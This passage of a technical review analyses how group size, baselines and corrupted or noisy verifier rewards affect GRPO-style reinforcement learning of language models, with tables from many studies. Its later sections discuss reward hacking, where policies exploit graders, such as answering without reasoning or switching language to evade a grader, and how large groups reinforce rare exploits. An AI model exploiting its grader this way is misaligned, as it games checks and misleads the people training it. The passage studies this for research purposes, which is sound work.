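They argue that GRPO does not need an accurate baseline because it learns from the contrast between correct and wrong responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update from a group containing both is the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by a factor for the whole group. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, has a similar structure. One correct and one wrong response are enough for such a contrast.

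When a pair contains one correct and one wrong response, the normalised advantages are always +1 and −1. A correct response is paired with a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p, which is its true advantage. The standard deviation of a mixed pair is always 0.5, so dividing by it doesn't change the relative weight of prompts. Groups of two therefore maximise the plain success rate, while groups of sixteen give extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Changing the group size from two to sixteen thus changes the objective as well as the accuracy of the baseline.

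Wu and colleagues trained three models, two of them on two datasets. The table averages their accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Model and training data | Untrained | G = 2 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% |
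| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO problems | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO problems | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% |

The average accuracy gap between groups of two and groups of sixteen is one point. The 98.1% figure slightly understates this gap because it includes accuracy the models had before training. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of sixteen did, with an eighth of the responses.

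The saving may not come from the small groups, though. Both kinds of run made ten passes over about 7,500 prompts with 512 responses per update. Training took about 2,340 updates with groups of sixteen, which put 32 prompts in each batch, and about 290 updates with groups of two, which put 256 in each. Wu and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by eight for the groups of two to make up for having fewer updates. A run with groups of sixteen, the same high learning rate and an eighth of the training might have done just as well, but they do not report one.

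The difference in learning rate may also explain why *MC-GRPO* found a much larger loss, 5.6 points, when groups were cut from eight responses to two. It does not give the number of epochs or updates, but its run with groups of eight took 3.6 times as long as its run with groups of two, so the shorter run probably used the same prompts with about a quarter as many responses. *MC-GRPO* lists only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶. If its batch size counted responses, as is usual in the software it used, the run with groups of two also took only a quarter as many steps. That run may have stopped too early.

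Using fewer responses should hurt most on hard problems. Wu and colleagues prove that splitting sixteen attempts into eight successive pairs does not lower the chance of finding a correct answer, as long as the policy does not get worse between pairs. That proof compares equal numbers of attempts, but over ten epochs of their runs, each problem got 20 attempts with groups of two and 160 with groups of sixteen. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of finding at least one correct answer in 20 attempts and an 80% chance in 160.

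### Comparisons with a controlled budget

An experiment has to control the total number of responses to separate the effect of group size from that of the amount of training. Three more studies did so to different degrees. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, started from a single response per prompt. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided fixed budgets in many ways. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compared four group sizes at equal data and at equal computation.

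| Study | Group sizes | Held fixed | Changed along with the group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MC-GRPO* | 2 to 8 | Probably the prompts and the number of epochs | Total responses, probably updates |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 and 16 | Prompts, epochs, responses per update | Total responses, updates, learning rate |
| Lian | 2 to 8 | Apparently prompts per update | Responses per update |
| *Scaling Behaviors* | 4 to 32 | Prompts per update | Responses per update |
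| Xie and colleagues, main comparison | 1 to 256 | Responses per update | Prompts per update |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8 to 2,048 | Total responses | Prompts per update, updates or both |

When the prompts stay fixed, larger groups generally perform better. In *Scaling Behaviors*, groups of 32 had the lowest error for a given number of prompts, but when computation was held equal, the best size depended on the compute budget. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Groups of four did better than groups of two, but increasing the size from four to eight helped little. These results do not isolate the effect of the baseline, because larger groups also provide more responses to learn from.

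Xie and colleagues came closest to isolating it. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with 32 prompts per update. In the simplest version, the policy generated one response per prompt, and the algorithm used the raw reward of 0 or 1 with no baseline. The second version generated eight responses per prompt but used seven of them only to calculate the advantage of the first, so the gradient included the same amount of data as in the simplest version. The third version trained on all eight responses.

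| Model and data | One response, no baseline | One response, advantage from eight | Eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 45% | 48% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 27% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B, MATH | 19% | 19% | 21% |

The baseline and division by the standard deviation together added 0 to 10 points, and learning from all eight responses added another 2 to 8. On five of the six combinations, the policy improved considerably even without a baseline. On the sixth, OLMo-2 on MATH, neither change helped much, so the lack of a baseline does not explain why that model improved less.

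They also kept the number of responses per update at 256 and varied the group size from 1 to 256. Groups of eight were best or nearly best on all six combinations and scored 1 to 16 points higher than groups of one. Part of this gap comes from the lack of a useful baseline, because a group of one provides no mean to subtract.

In a further experiment, they calculated the advantage partly from stored responses that earlier versions of the policy had written to the same prompt. One new response with seven stored ones did about as well as eight new ones. This suggests that a slightly outdated baseline is good enough. But this result is hard to reconcile with the table, in which one response with a completely up-to-date baseline did worse than eight.

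### Why the best group size grows with the budget

Cheng and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, which used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. They measured the total budget as prompts per update times group size times number of updates, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of responses per update. They used two training sets, one of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved on 30 to 60% of attempts and one of problems it solved on at most 6.25%.

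With 32 prompts per update, the policy improved quickly with small groups and then levelled off. With larger groups it improved more slowly at first but ended up better, so the best group size rose with the budget. The best size stopped rising at about 512 on the easier problems and at a lower number on the harder ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower limit to the many responses that large groups use on problems the policy cannot yet solve. The same trend appeared with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, although the best sizes differed.

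Such large groups must help in ways other than making the baseline more accurate. The baseline's error already adds negligible noise at G = 64, so improving the baseline further by going from 64 to 512 responses can bring almost no benefit. Cheng and colleagues also report the trend for PPO, which normally takes its baseline from a critic.

One of these is a less noisy update, because 32 prompts with 512 responses each make a batch of 16,384 responses. Another is that large groups are more likely to include rare successes. A policy that solves a problem 3% of the time succeeds at least once in 22% of groups of eight and 86% of groups of 64. On the harder problems, larger groups mainly increased the share that the policy solved at least once in four attempts, and on the easier ones, the share that it solved in all four.

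Cheng and colleagues also point to interference, in which an update that improves the policy on one problem harms it on another. At the same number of responses, success rates varied more across problems after training with groups of eight than with groups of 128. Some of the easier problems ended with success rates near zero, even though the original model had solved them at least 30% of the time. Larger groups spread each update more evenly over the problems in that update.

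Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of responses per update at 8,192 and varied how they were split between more prompts and larger groups. On the easier problems, more prompts worked better when training had few updates, and larger groups worked better when it had many. The pattern on the harder problems was irregular. A small training set also limits the useful group size. When the set shrank from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size rose no higher than 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

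These results don't show whether two responses are enough, because the smallest group was eight. Gong and colleagues compared smaller groups too, and found that groups of four were sometimes the best fixed size and sometimes the worst. So even with an equal budget, whether small groups do worse depends on the problems.

### Training only on positive advantages

If wrong positive advantages were the main danger, discarding the negative ones should make matters worse, because the two kinds of error could no longer cancel. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, tested this with groups of eight on 1,800 GSM8K problems. A correct answer earned 1, and following the required format earned another 0.1. The table gives the average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks:

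| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| Imitating the best response in each group (RAFT) | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| Raw rewards, no baseline | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |
| Group advantages, no clipping | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The three methods that never lower the probability of a response (positive-only GRPO, RAFT and training on raw rewards) did worse than GRPO on every model, although the differences for Llama are too small to mean much. Positive-only GRPO and RAFT left the smallest model worse than it was before training. Removing the clipping, which limits each step, did no harm, so the negative advantages seem to matter more.

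Positive-only training should still update the model in the right direction on average when rewards are only 0 and 1, but the format bonus adds other values. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong and four of them follow the format, dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of +1, the same as correct answers get in a group with four successes. Positive-only training then makes those four wrong answers more likely and does not use the other four. This happens most often with a weak model, which is consistent with the collapse of the smallest one.

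Another possible cause is committal behaviour, in which the policy tends to repeat responses it has already sampled because training never directly lowers the probability of any response. This might explain why RAFT, which imitates the best of eight answers even when all eight are wrong, damaged the smallest model so badly. Carrino and colleagues did not run an experiment that separates the two causes.

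### Removing groups in which every answer is wrong

A group of wrong answers with equal rewards gives every answer an advantage of zero, so removing it changes the update only through its replacement and any KL or entropy terms. In longer runs with groups of two, Wu and colleagues replaced groups whose rewards were all equal. These runs did better than ordinary GRPO with groups of sixteen and took less time. Replacement can help most with pairs, because half of all pairs have equal rewards even on a prompt that the policy solves half the time.

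Lian found the opposite for DAPO with groups of eight. With dynamic sampling, which replaces uniform groups, accuracy on Countdown stopped improving after about 75 steps, while training without it kept making progress. Dynamic sampling also made each step more than 25% slower. DAPO without dynamic sampling had the best overall results of all the versions Lian compared, including PPO and GRPO.

Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can discard all the correct responses and then reinforce the best of the remaining poor ones. But dynamic sampling normally discards only groups whose responses all have the same reward, so it should not remove correct answers from a mixed group. With a two-valued reward, a wrong answer also could not gain a positive advantage. Lian's explanation could apply only where other rewards, such as one for format, score some wrong answers higher than others. It therefore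 remains unclear why accuracy stalled.

Cheng and colleagues tried a more limited filter, which removed the KL and entropy terms for groups with equal rewards. It made training on hard problems more stable but led to lower rewards than removing both terms altogether.

Filtering is much easier to justify when wrong answers can earn different rewards. In the household tasks with a prediction bonus, removing the groups in which every response failed prevented most of the collapse. This helped by removing a misleading reward, not by making the baseline more accurate.

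### Group sizes in published recipes

Published recipes mostly use groups large enough that the baseline's error is a minor source of noise. *DeepSeekMath* trained its 7-billion-parameter model with 64 responses per question. Wu and colleagues treat 16 as the regular size for GRPO, and *MC-GRPO* describes 8 to 32 as the range where GRPO works well. Academic experiments often use 8, as Carrino and colleagues did. Groups of 2 and 4 appear mainly in studies of small groups or where memory and computing time are limited.

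In a group of 16, the estimated baseline adds about 7% to the noise within a prompt. For these recipes, the choice between 16 and 64 depends more on rare successes and total batch size than on wrong signs. Smaller groups may also need different settings. When Lian trained with DAPO using groups of two and no KL penalty, the policy moved far from its starting point and performed poorly.

### Accuracy and reward hacking

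Benchmark accuracy does not measure reward hacking, because these experiments reward correct final answers in training and then test for correct final answers on new problems. If a policy learns to guess, or reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, its reward and its benchmark score can both rise. A policy trained with small groups could therefore match the accuracy of one trained with large groups but have learned worse habits, or better ones, without the scores showing it.

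Lian observed that when the KL penalty was weak, GRPO produced shorter and shorter responses, some of which gave the answer with no reasoning and still earned the reward. Lian attributes the shortening to GRPO's division by response length, which favours short correct answers, and not to group size. A larger reward for the required format counteracted the shortening.

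## Training runs with deliberately corrupted rewards

Researchers study grading errors separately from sampling errors by starting with an accurate checker and changing some of its grades before the policy trains on them. They know which grades are wrong and can still test the trained policy with the original checker.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a *false positive* is a wrong answer that earns 1, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that earns 0. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the prompt or the response. The distinction matters because a policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but cannot learn to avoid random errors.

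Egashira and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic with four responses per problem. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the rewards delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. In another run, the grader rejected every answer written in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. Response features that the grader wrongly rewards are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to exploit them.

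### Uniform groups that look mixed

A group in which every answer is correct should produce no update. If the grader independently marks each correct answer wrong with probability q, the group looks mixed with probability

1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no grade flips and that every grade flips. At q = 0.1, the result is 18% for groups of two, 57% for groups of eight and 81% for groups of 16.

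If one reward is flipped in a group of eight correct answers, the answer with the flipped reward gets a centred advantage of −0.875 and the other seven get +0.125. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calculates normalised advantages of −2.47 and +0.35, using G − 1 in the standard deviation. GRPO therefore strongly discourages a correct answer in a group that should have had no effect on training.

False positives likewise make groups of wrong answers look mixed. If the grader accepts each wrong answer with probability q, this happens as often as it does to all-correct groups when the grader rejects correct answers at the same rate. A lone false positive in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.47, so GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would the only correct solution to a hard problem. False positives matter most on hard prompts, where many groups contain no correct answer. Once the policy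 solves most prompts, false negatives in all-correct groups become common.

These errors add noise to uniform groups but no bias. Every answer in the group is equally likely to be flipped, so its advantage averages zero over the grader's possible flips. In other groups, the average effect depends on the true-positive rate t, which is the share of correct answers that earn 1, and the false-positive rate f. An answer with true reward r earns on average

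f + (t − f) · r

Centring removes the constant f, so the average centred update is t − f times as large as with correct grades. If both rates are the same on every prompt and t exceeds f, the corrupted grades shrink the average update over the whole batch but don't change its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes this, because the flips affect the divisor more on some prompts than on others. In large groups, a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time normally gets 5 times the weight of one it solves half the time. With 10% false negatives, it gets only 1.6 times the weight. The weight of a prompt with a 1% success rate hardly changes. With binary rewards, the average update on each prompt still has the right direction, but the sum over prompts can point in a different direction. With graded rewards, even a single prompt's update can be wrong, as with the overconfident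 forecasts.

The division also makes larger groups more sensitive to flipped rewards on solved prompts. The table compares the noise, measured as the mean squared advantage, on an always-solved prompt with 10% false negatives and on a prompt where half the responses earn a reward of 1.

| Group size | All-correct groups that look mixed | Noise relative to the balanced prompt, centred | The same, normalised |
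|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 36% | 36% |
| 8 | 57% | 36% | 57% |
| 16 | 81% | 36% | 81% |

Sakib counted how many all-correct groups looked mixed in training runs with groups of eight responses, where 10% of correct responses were marked wrong. Of 3,726 all-correct groups, 2,080 (55.8%) looked mixed, close to the predicted 57%.

Real checkers probably make fewer all-correct groups look mixed at the same error rate, because their errors cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight, though shared prompt difficulty may explain part of it. If each prompt had its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution chosen to give that correlation and a mean of 10%, only about 21% of all-correct groups would look mixed.

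### When learning turns into unlearning

Since the average update is t − f times the correct one, training should improve the policy if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and make it worse if the reverse is true. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this difference J, after Youden's index in statistics. They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The results below are averages over five runs:

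| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was slightly negative. In the run with 70% false negatives, most correct answers received a reward of 0 and so could never have a positive advantage, yet the policy still improved. Random errors keep the share of advantages with the wrong sign above some minimum at any group size, but this minimum does not stop the policy from learning.

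The threshold does not depend on group size either, because G does not appear in t − f. A larger group averages out more of the noise, but if J is negative, the policy just gets worse more steadily.

The two runs at J = 0.3 have the same average centred update but different amounts of noise. If the policy solves 12.8% of attempts, a grader with 70% false negatives accepts 3.8% of responses, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19. A grader with 70% false positives accepts 74%, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Normalising by the standard deviation therefore makes the useful part of the update 2.3 times as large with false negatives as with false positives. The two are equal at a success rate of 50%, and the advantage reverses above it, so false positives may do more harm here mainly because the problems were hard for the model. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that false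 positives do less harm than false negatives late in training, when the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² in training time t without false negatives but only as 1/t with them.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, noise slows training but does not change the final result as long as J is positive. Their runs do not fully test this because they stopped after two epochs, when the noisier runs were still behind.

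A KL penalty changes the prediction. Noise in the grades weakens the pull of the reward but not the pull of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower success rate than without noise, and longer training does not close the gap. Rad and colleagues derive this result, as do El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

J also does not fully predict how much noise a given model can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe PPO runs that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the noise should only have slowed learning.

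### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias from the grades. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each grade with

corrected reward = (grade − f) / (t − f)

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, the correction changes a grade of 1 to 1.14 and a grade of 0 to −0.29. Averaged over the grader's random errors, the corrected reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

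They first tested this on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and artificial flips:

| False positives, false negatives | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
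| 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row, but probably not by repairing wrong grades. It subtracts f from each grade and divides by t − f. Centring cancels the subtraction, and the divisor is the same for every response because El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all prompts. The correction therefore multiplies all advantages by a constant, 1.43 in the first noisy row and 10 in the last. Such a constant has little effect on AdamW's updates, except that it weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Llama scored up to five points higher with corrected grades than with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect, but the weaker KL penalty may explain it. Lowering the penalty without correcting the grades would test this.

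In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have, which they obtain by subtracting the variance due to flips. They tested it on Qwen3-0.6B with two real reward models, whose scores they turned into grades of 0 and 1:

| Reward model | GRPO | Corrected grades, usual division | Corrected grades, new division |
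|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues conclude from the middle column that correcting the grades alone is harmful. But by their own argument, the first two columns show results from the same algorithm, so the 3.7-point difference in the first row must come almost entirely from chance variation between runs. The gains in the last column, 2.6 and 2.8 points, are smaller than that difference.

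The new division also magnifies the effect of individual grading mistakes. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, if one answer in a group of eight correct answers is wrongly marked incorrect, its advantage is −4.85 instead of −2.47. The method can restore the average size of the update but cannot identify which grade was wrong.

To estimate the error rates of real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and damaged half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers. The false-positive and false-negative rates were 22% and 32% for the first reward model, and 2% and 39% for the second. With Dr. GRPO, correcting for these rates added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K, and 1.5 and 0.1 points for the two policies on programming problems. Answers damaged on purpose may be easier to recognise than a policy's own mistakes, so the actual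 false-positive rates could be higher. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own errors, even with the true error rates.

### Errors shared by a whole group

A group-relative advantage depends on differences between grades, so it matters whether errors affect a group's responses separately or together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared both kinds on short Python problems, where the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Each noisy run flipped 10% of the results:

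| What flips together | Best reward, Qwen3-8B | Best reward, GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All results of one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is still 80% of the correct one, and groups with identical rewards stay that way. Flipping individual rewards at the same rate weakens the average signal equally, but also creates false differences within groups. This would explain why individual flips did more damage, though most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

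When Plesner and colleagues flipped whole groups more often, Qwen3-8B lost less than one point at rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than one point is possible at that rate.

Sakib turned the idea into a training method called paired rollouts. In a simulated environment, the trainer controls the random events, so it can expose all responses in a group to the same ones. A grader that wrongly rejects correct results then rejects either all the correct results in a group or none of them, so a group of all-correct responses never gets mixed rewards. On average, the leave-one-out update is the same as when each response gets its own random events.

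Pairing can also increase noise. When a shared error makes the whole group fail, the group loses its entire update, including any useful part. In an example with one parameter and groups of eight, Sakib calculated that pairing cut the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient.

To test pairing, Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to handle office requests with 13 software tools. One set of runs had random tool failures, and another had a grader that rejected 10% of correct results. Sakib registered the criteria for success in advance, although one run had already finished. Pairing had to raise the success rate, averaged over training, by at least 3 percentage points, and the difference had to be positive for all three random seeds.

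| | Tool failures | Grader errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in gradient noise | 40–63% | 21–30% |
| Average gain over training, with 95% interval (points) | +3.7 (−0.4 to +7.8) | +0.3 (−2.9 to +3.3) |
| Final success, paired | 66.8% | 89.4% |
| Final success, separate events | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Preregistered criterion | Missed | Missed |

With tool failures, the average gain was large enough, but one seed had a difference of −0.2 points. With grader errors, the average gain was almost zero. Sakib measured gradient noise only on policies trained with tool failures, so the noise reduction for grader errors may have been different in runs trained with those errors.

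In the runs with separate grader errors, more than half of the all-correct groups had false differences in reward, yet the final success rate was only 1.9 points below that of two runs without errors. One reason may be that flipping a reward in an all-correct group mostly moves probability from one correct answer to others. The comparison is rough, because repeating one paired run on different hardware changed its average success during training by 5 points.

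### False successes in simulated environments

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies errors made by a language model that simulates WebShop, an online shop. The simulator predicts the pages an agent sees and decides whether its purchase succeeded. Replaying the agent's actions in the real software gives the correct grade, so the researchers could count the simulator's errors without adding any.

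The 9,216 attempts came from nine saved versions of the agent and were collected in groups of eight. Depending on the version, the simulator misjudged 4 to 14% of attempts. Of the 434 groups that contained an error, 422 had different advantages after correction. In the other 12, the simulator had misjudged all eight attempts in the same direction, so the eight rewards were equal to one another both before and after correction.

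Correcting only the false successes removed 72 to 90% of the advantage error, which Mao and colleagues define as the average absolute change in advantages when all grades are corrected. Correcting only the false failures removed 9 to 25%. False successes were 3 to 11 times as common as false failures, which explains much of the difference. In ALFWorld, an environment of household tasks, false failures were about twice as common as false successes, so a check designed only for WebShop's errors could miss most of ALFWorld's.

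Correcting false successes also helped most in training. Starting from the same partly trained agent, Mao and colleagues corrected the rewards in a random half of the groups:

| Correction | Success rate on 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| False failures only | 52.5% |
| Both kinds of error | 55.0% |
| False successes only | 60.5% |

There is no obvious reason why correcting both kinds of error should work less well than correcting one, so the 5.5-point gap probably reflects how much single runs vary. All three corrections still beat no correction by more than 5.5 points.

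The overall error rate can be a poor predictor of how much grading errors affect training. In a set of tool-use environments, a program and a language-model judge disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 grades, yet 139 of the 144 groups had zero advantages under both. Mao and colleagues therefore check the groups whose advantages they expect to change most, instead of those most likely to contain errors. When they checked a quarter of the groups this way, success after further training rose to 61.0%, compared with 53.5% for random checks and 59.5% for checks aimed at likely errors.

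As the agent trained in the simulator, false successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts between updates 30 and 75. Recurring errors do not always become more frequent. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

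### Random rewards

The most extreme corruption is a reward unrelated to the response. If a coin toss gives each response 0 or 1, J is zero and the average update should be zero too, although 99% of groups of eight contain both rewards. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding a set of incorrect answers raised it by about 24.

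*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, which blocks further updates once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the direction of its advantage. Clipping can block both increases and decreases for a token with a probability of 0.05, but only decreases for a token at 0.9, because a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%. Random rewards therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely, which reinforces the policy's usual behaviour.

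Training with spurious rewards happened to help Qwen 2.5, which often writes out its reasoning as Python code and is more accurate when it does. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, writes that the share of such responses rose from about 65% to over 90% during this training. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this habit, improved little or got worse.

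Later work disputes both the explanation and the size of the effect. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal. The paper also finds gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which a habit specific to Qwen cannot explain.

Another possibility is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, correctly completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition.

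Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers underestimated the accuracy of the untrained models. Those models score higher with simple, standard prompts, so part of the apparent gain may be ability that the original prompt failed to bring out. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not yet show how much each contributes.

In the J = 0 condition of Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, every response had an even chance of a reward, and Qwen2.5-3B improved by only 0.6 points. Random rewards therefore do not produce large gains on every task, even within the Qwen family. On older mathematics benchmarks, however, a rise in a Qwen model's accuracy is weak evidence that a corrupted reward still carries useful information, unless random rewards produce a smaller rise. This affects much of the research, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta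 and Joshi's synthesis that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

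## Group size, baselines and reward hacking in experiments

Random grading errors mostly slow learning, but a policy can also learn to exploit the grader by producing a kind of response that reliably gets more reward than it deserves. Group size could affect how often the policy finds such an exploit and how strongly each update reinforces it.

### What group size does to a rare exploit

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses to a prompt exploit the grader and earn 1, while all the others fail and earn 0. A group of G responses contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.99^G. To find how hard training pushes towards the exploit, add up the advantages of the exploits in a group, divide by G and average over all groups. If h is the exploit rate, centred advantages give

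h(1 − h)(G − 1)/G

With normalised advantages, a group containing n exploits contributes √(n(G − n))/G. When exploits are rare, a fraction of about Gh of the groups contains exactly one, so the average contribution is about h√(G − 1).

| Group size | Groups with at least one exploit | Average push, centred | Average push, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.0074 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.0093 | 0.037 |
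| 64 | 47.4% | 0.0097 | 0.067 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.0099 | 0.099 |

A larger group is more likely to contain an exploit, but a batch of fixed size then has fewer groups. A batch of 512 responses has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one exploit, whether it is split into 128 groups of four or eight groups of 64.

With centred advantages, the push towards the exploit hardly depends on group size either, but with normalised ones it roughly quadruples between groups of 4 and groups of 64. Part of that increase is a change in overall scale, which AdamW largely removes, so it is fairer to compare this push with the push on a prompt where half the responses earn 1. The push towards the exploit is 4% as large as that one at every group size with centred advantages, and 4%, 8% and 13% as large at G = 4, 16 and 64 with normalised ones.

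A rare correct answer is reinforced in the same way, because the grader gives it the same reward. Large groups with normalised advantages therefore speed up learning from any rare response that the grader accepts, good or bad.

The exploit would have an advantage of 0.99 even with the exact average as baseline, so a poor baseline does not cause this push. If exploits of this kind are the main cause of reward hacking, group size should matter little under Dr. GRPO, and larger groups should make hacking somewhat more likely under GRPO. Hacking should instead become rarer as groups grow if the main cause is that small groups give some responses advantages with the wrong sign.

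### A test with a gold reward model

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The policy, Pythia 1B, first learned to summarise Reddit posts from human examples, then wrote two summaries of each post, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a proxy reward model, the same size as the policy, on about 116,000 of these choices. They then used Dr. GRPO to train the policy against the proxy for 2,000 steps. They measured true quality by the win rate, the share of posts on which the gold model prefers the policy's summary to the human one.

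The experiment compared ordinary Dr. GRPO with a method called SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to advantages whose sign is fragile. The reward model converts each response j into a vector of features z_j and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights w. The centred advantage is therefore A_j = w · (z_j − z̄), where z̄ is the group's average feature vector. If w moves by a distance ε, A_j changes by at most ε‖z_j − z̄‖. The smallest change in w that can flip the sign, which Ono and colleagues call the certified sign-preservation radius, is

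Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖z_j − z̄‖

The radius, Δ_j, is small if a response scores close to the group's average or has unusual features. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. It sets ε so that a fixed share of the batch, 40% in this test, has a radius below ε. The multiplier is negative for those responses, so the update moves in the opposite direction to the one the proxy reward implies. With ε = 0.3, for example, an advantage of +1.0 at a feature distance of 2 has a radius of 0.5 and shrinks to +0.4. An advantage of +0.2 at a distance of 1 has a radius of 0.2 and becomes −0.1. The method changes the size of the advantages and some of their signs, but leaves the reward model and the group mean unchanged.

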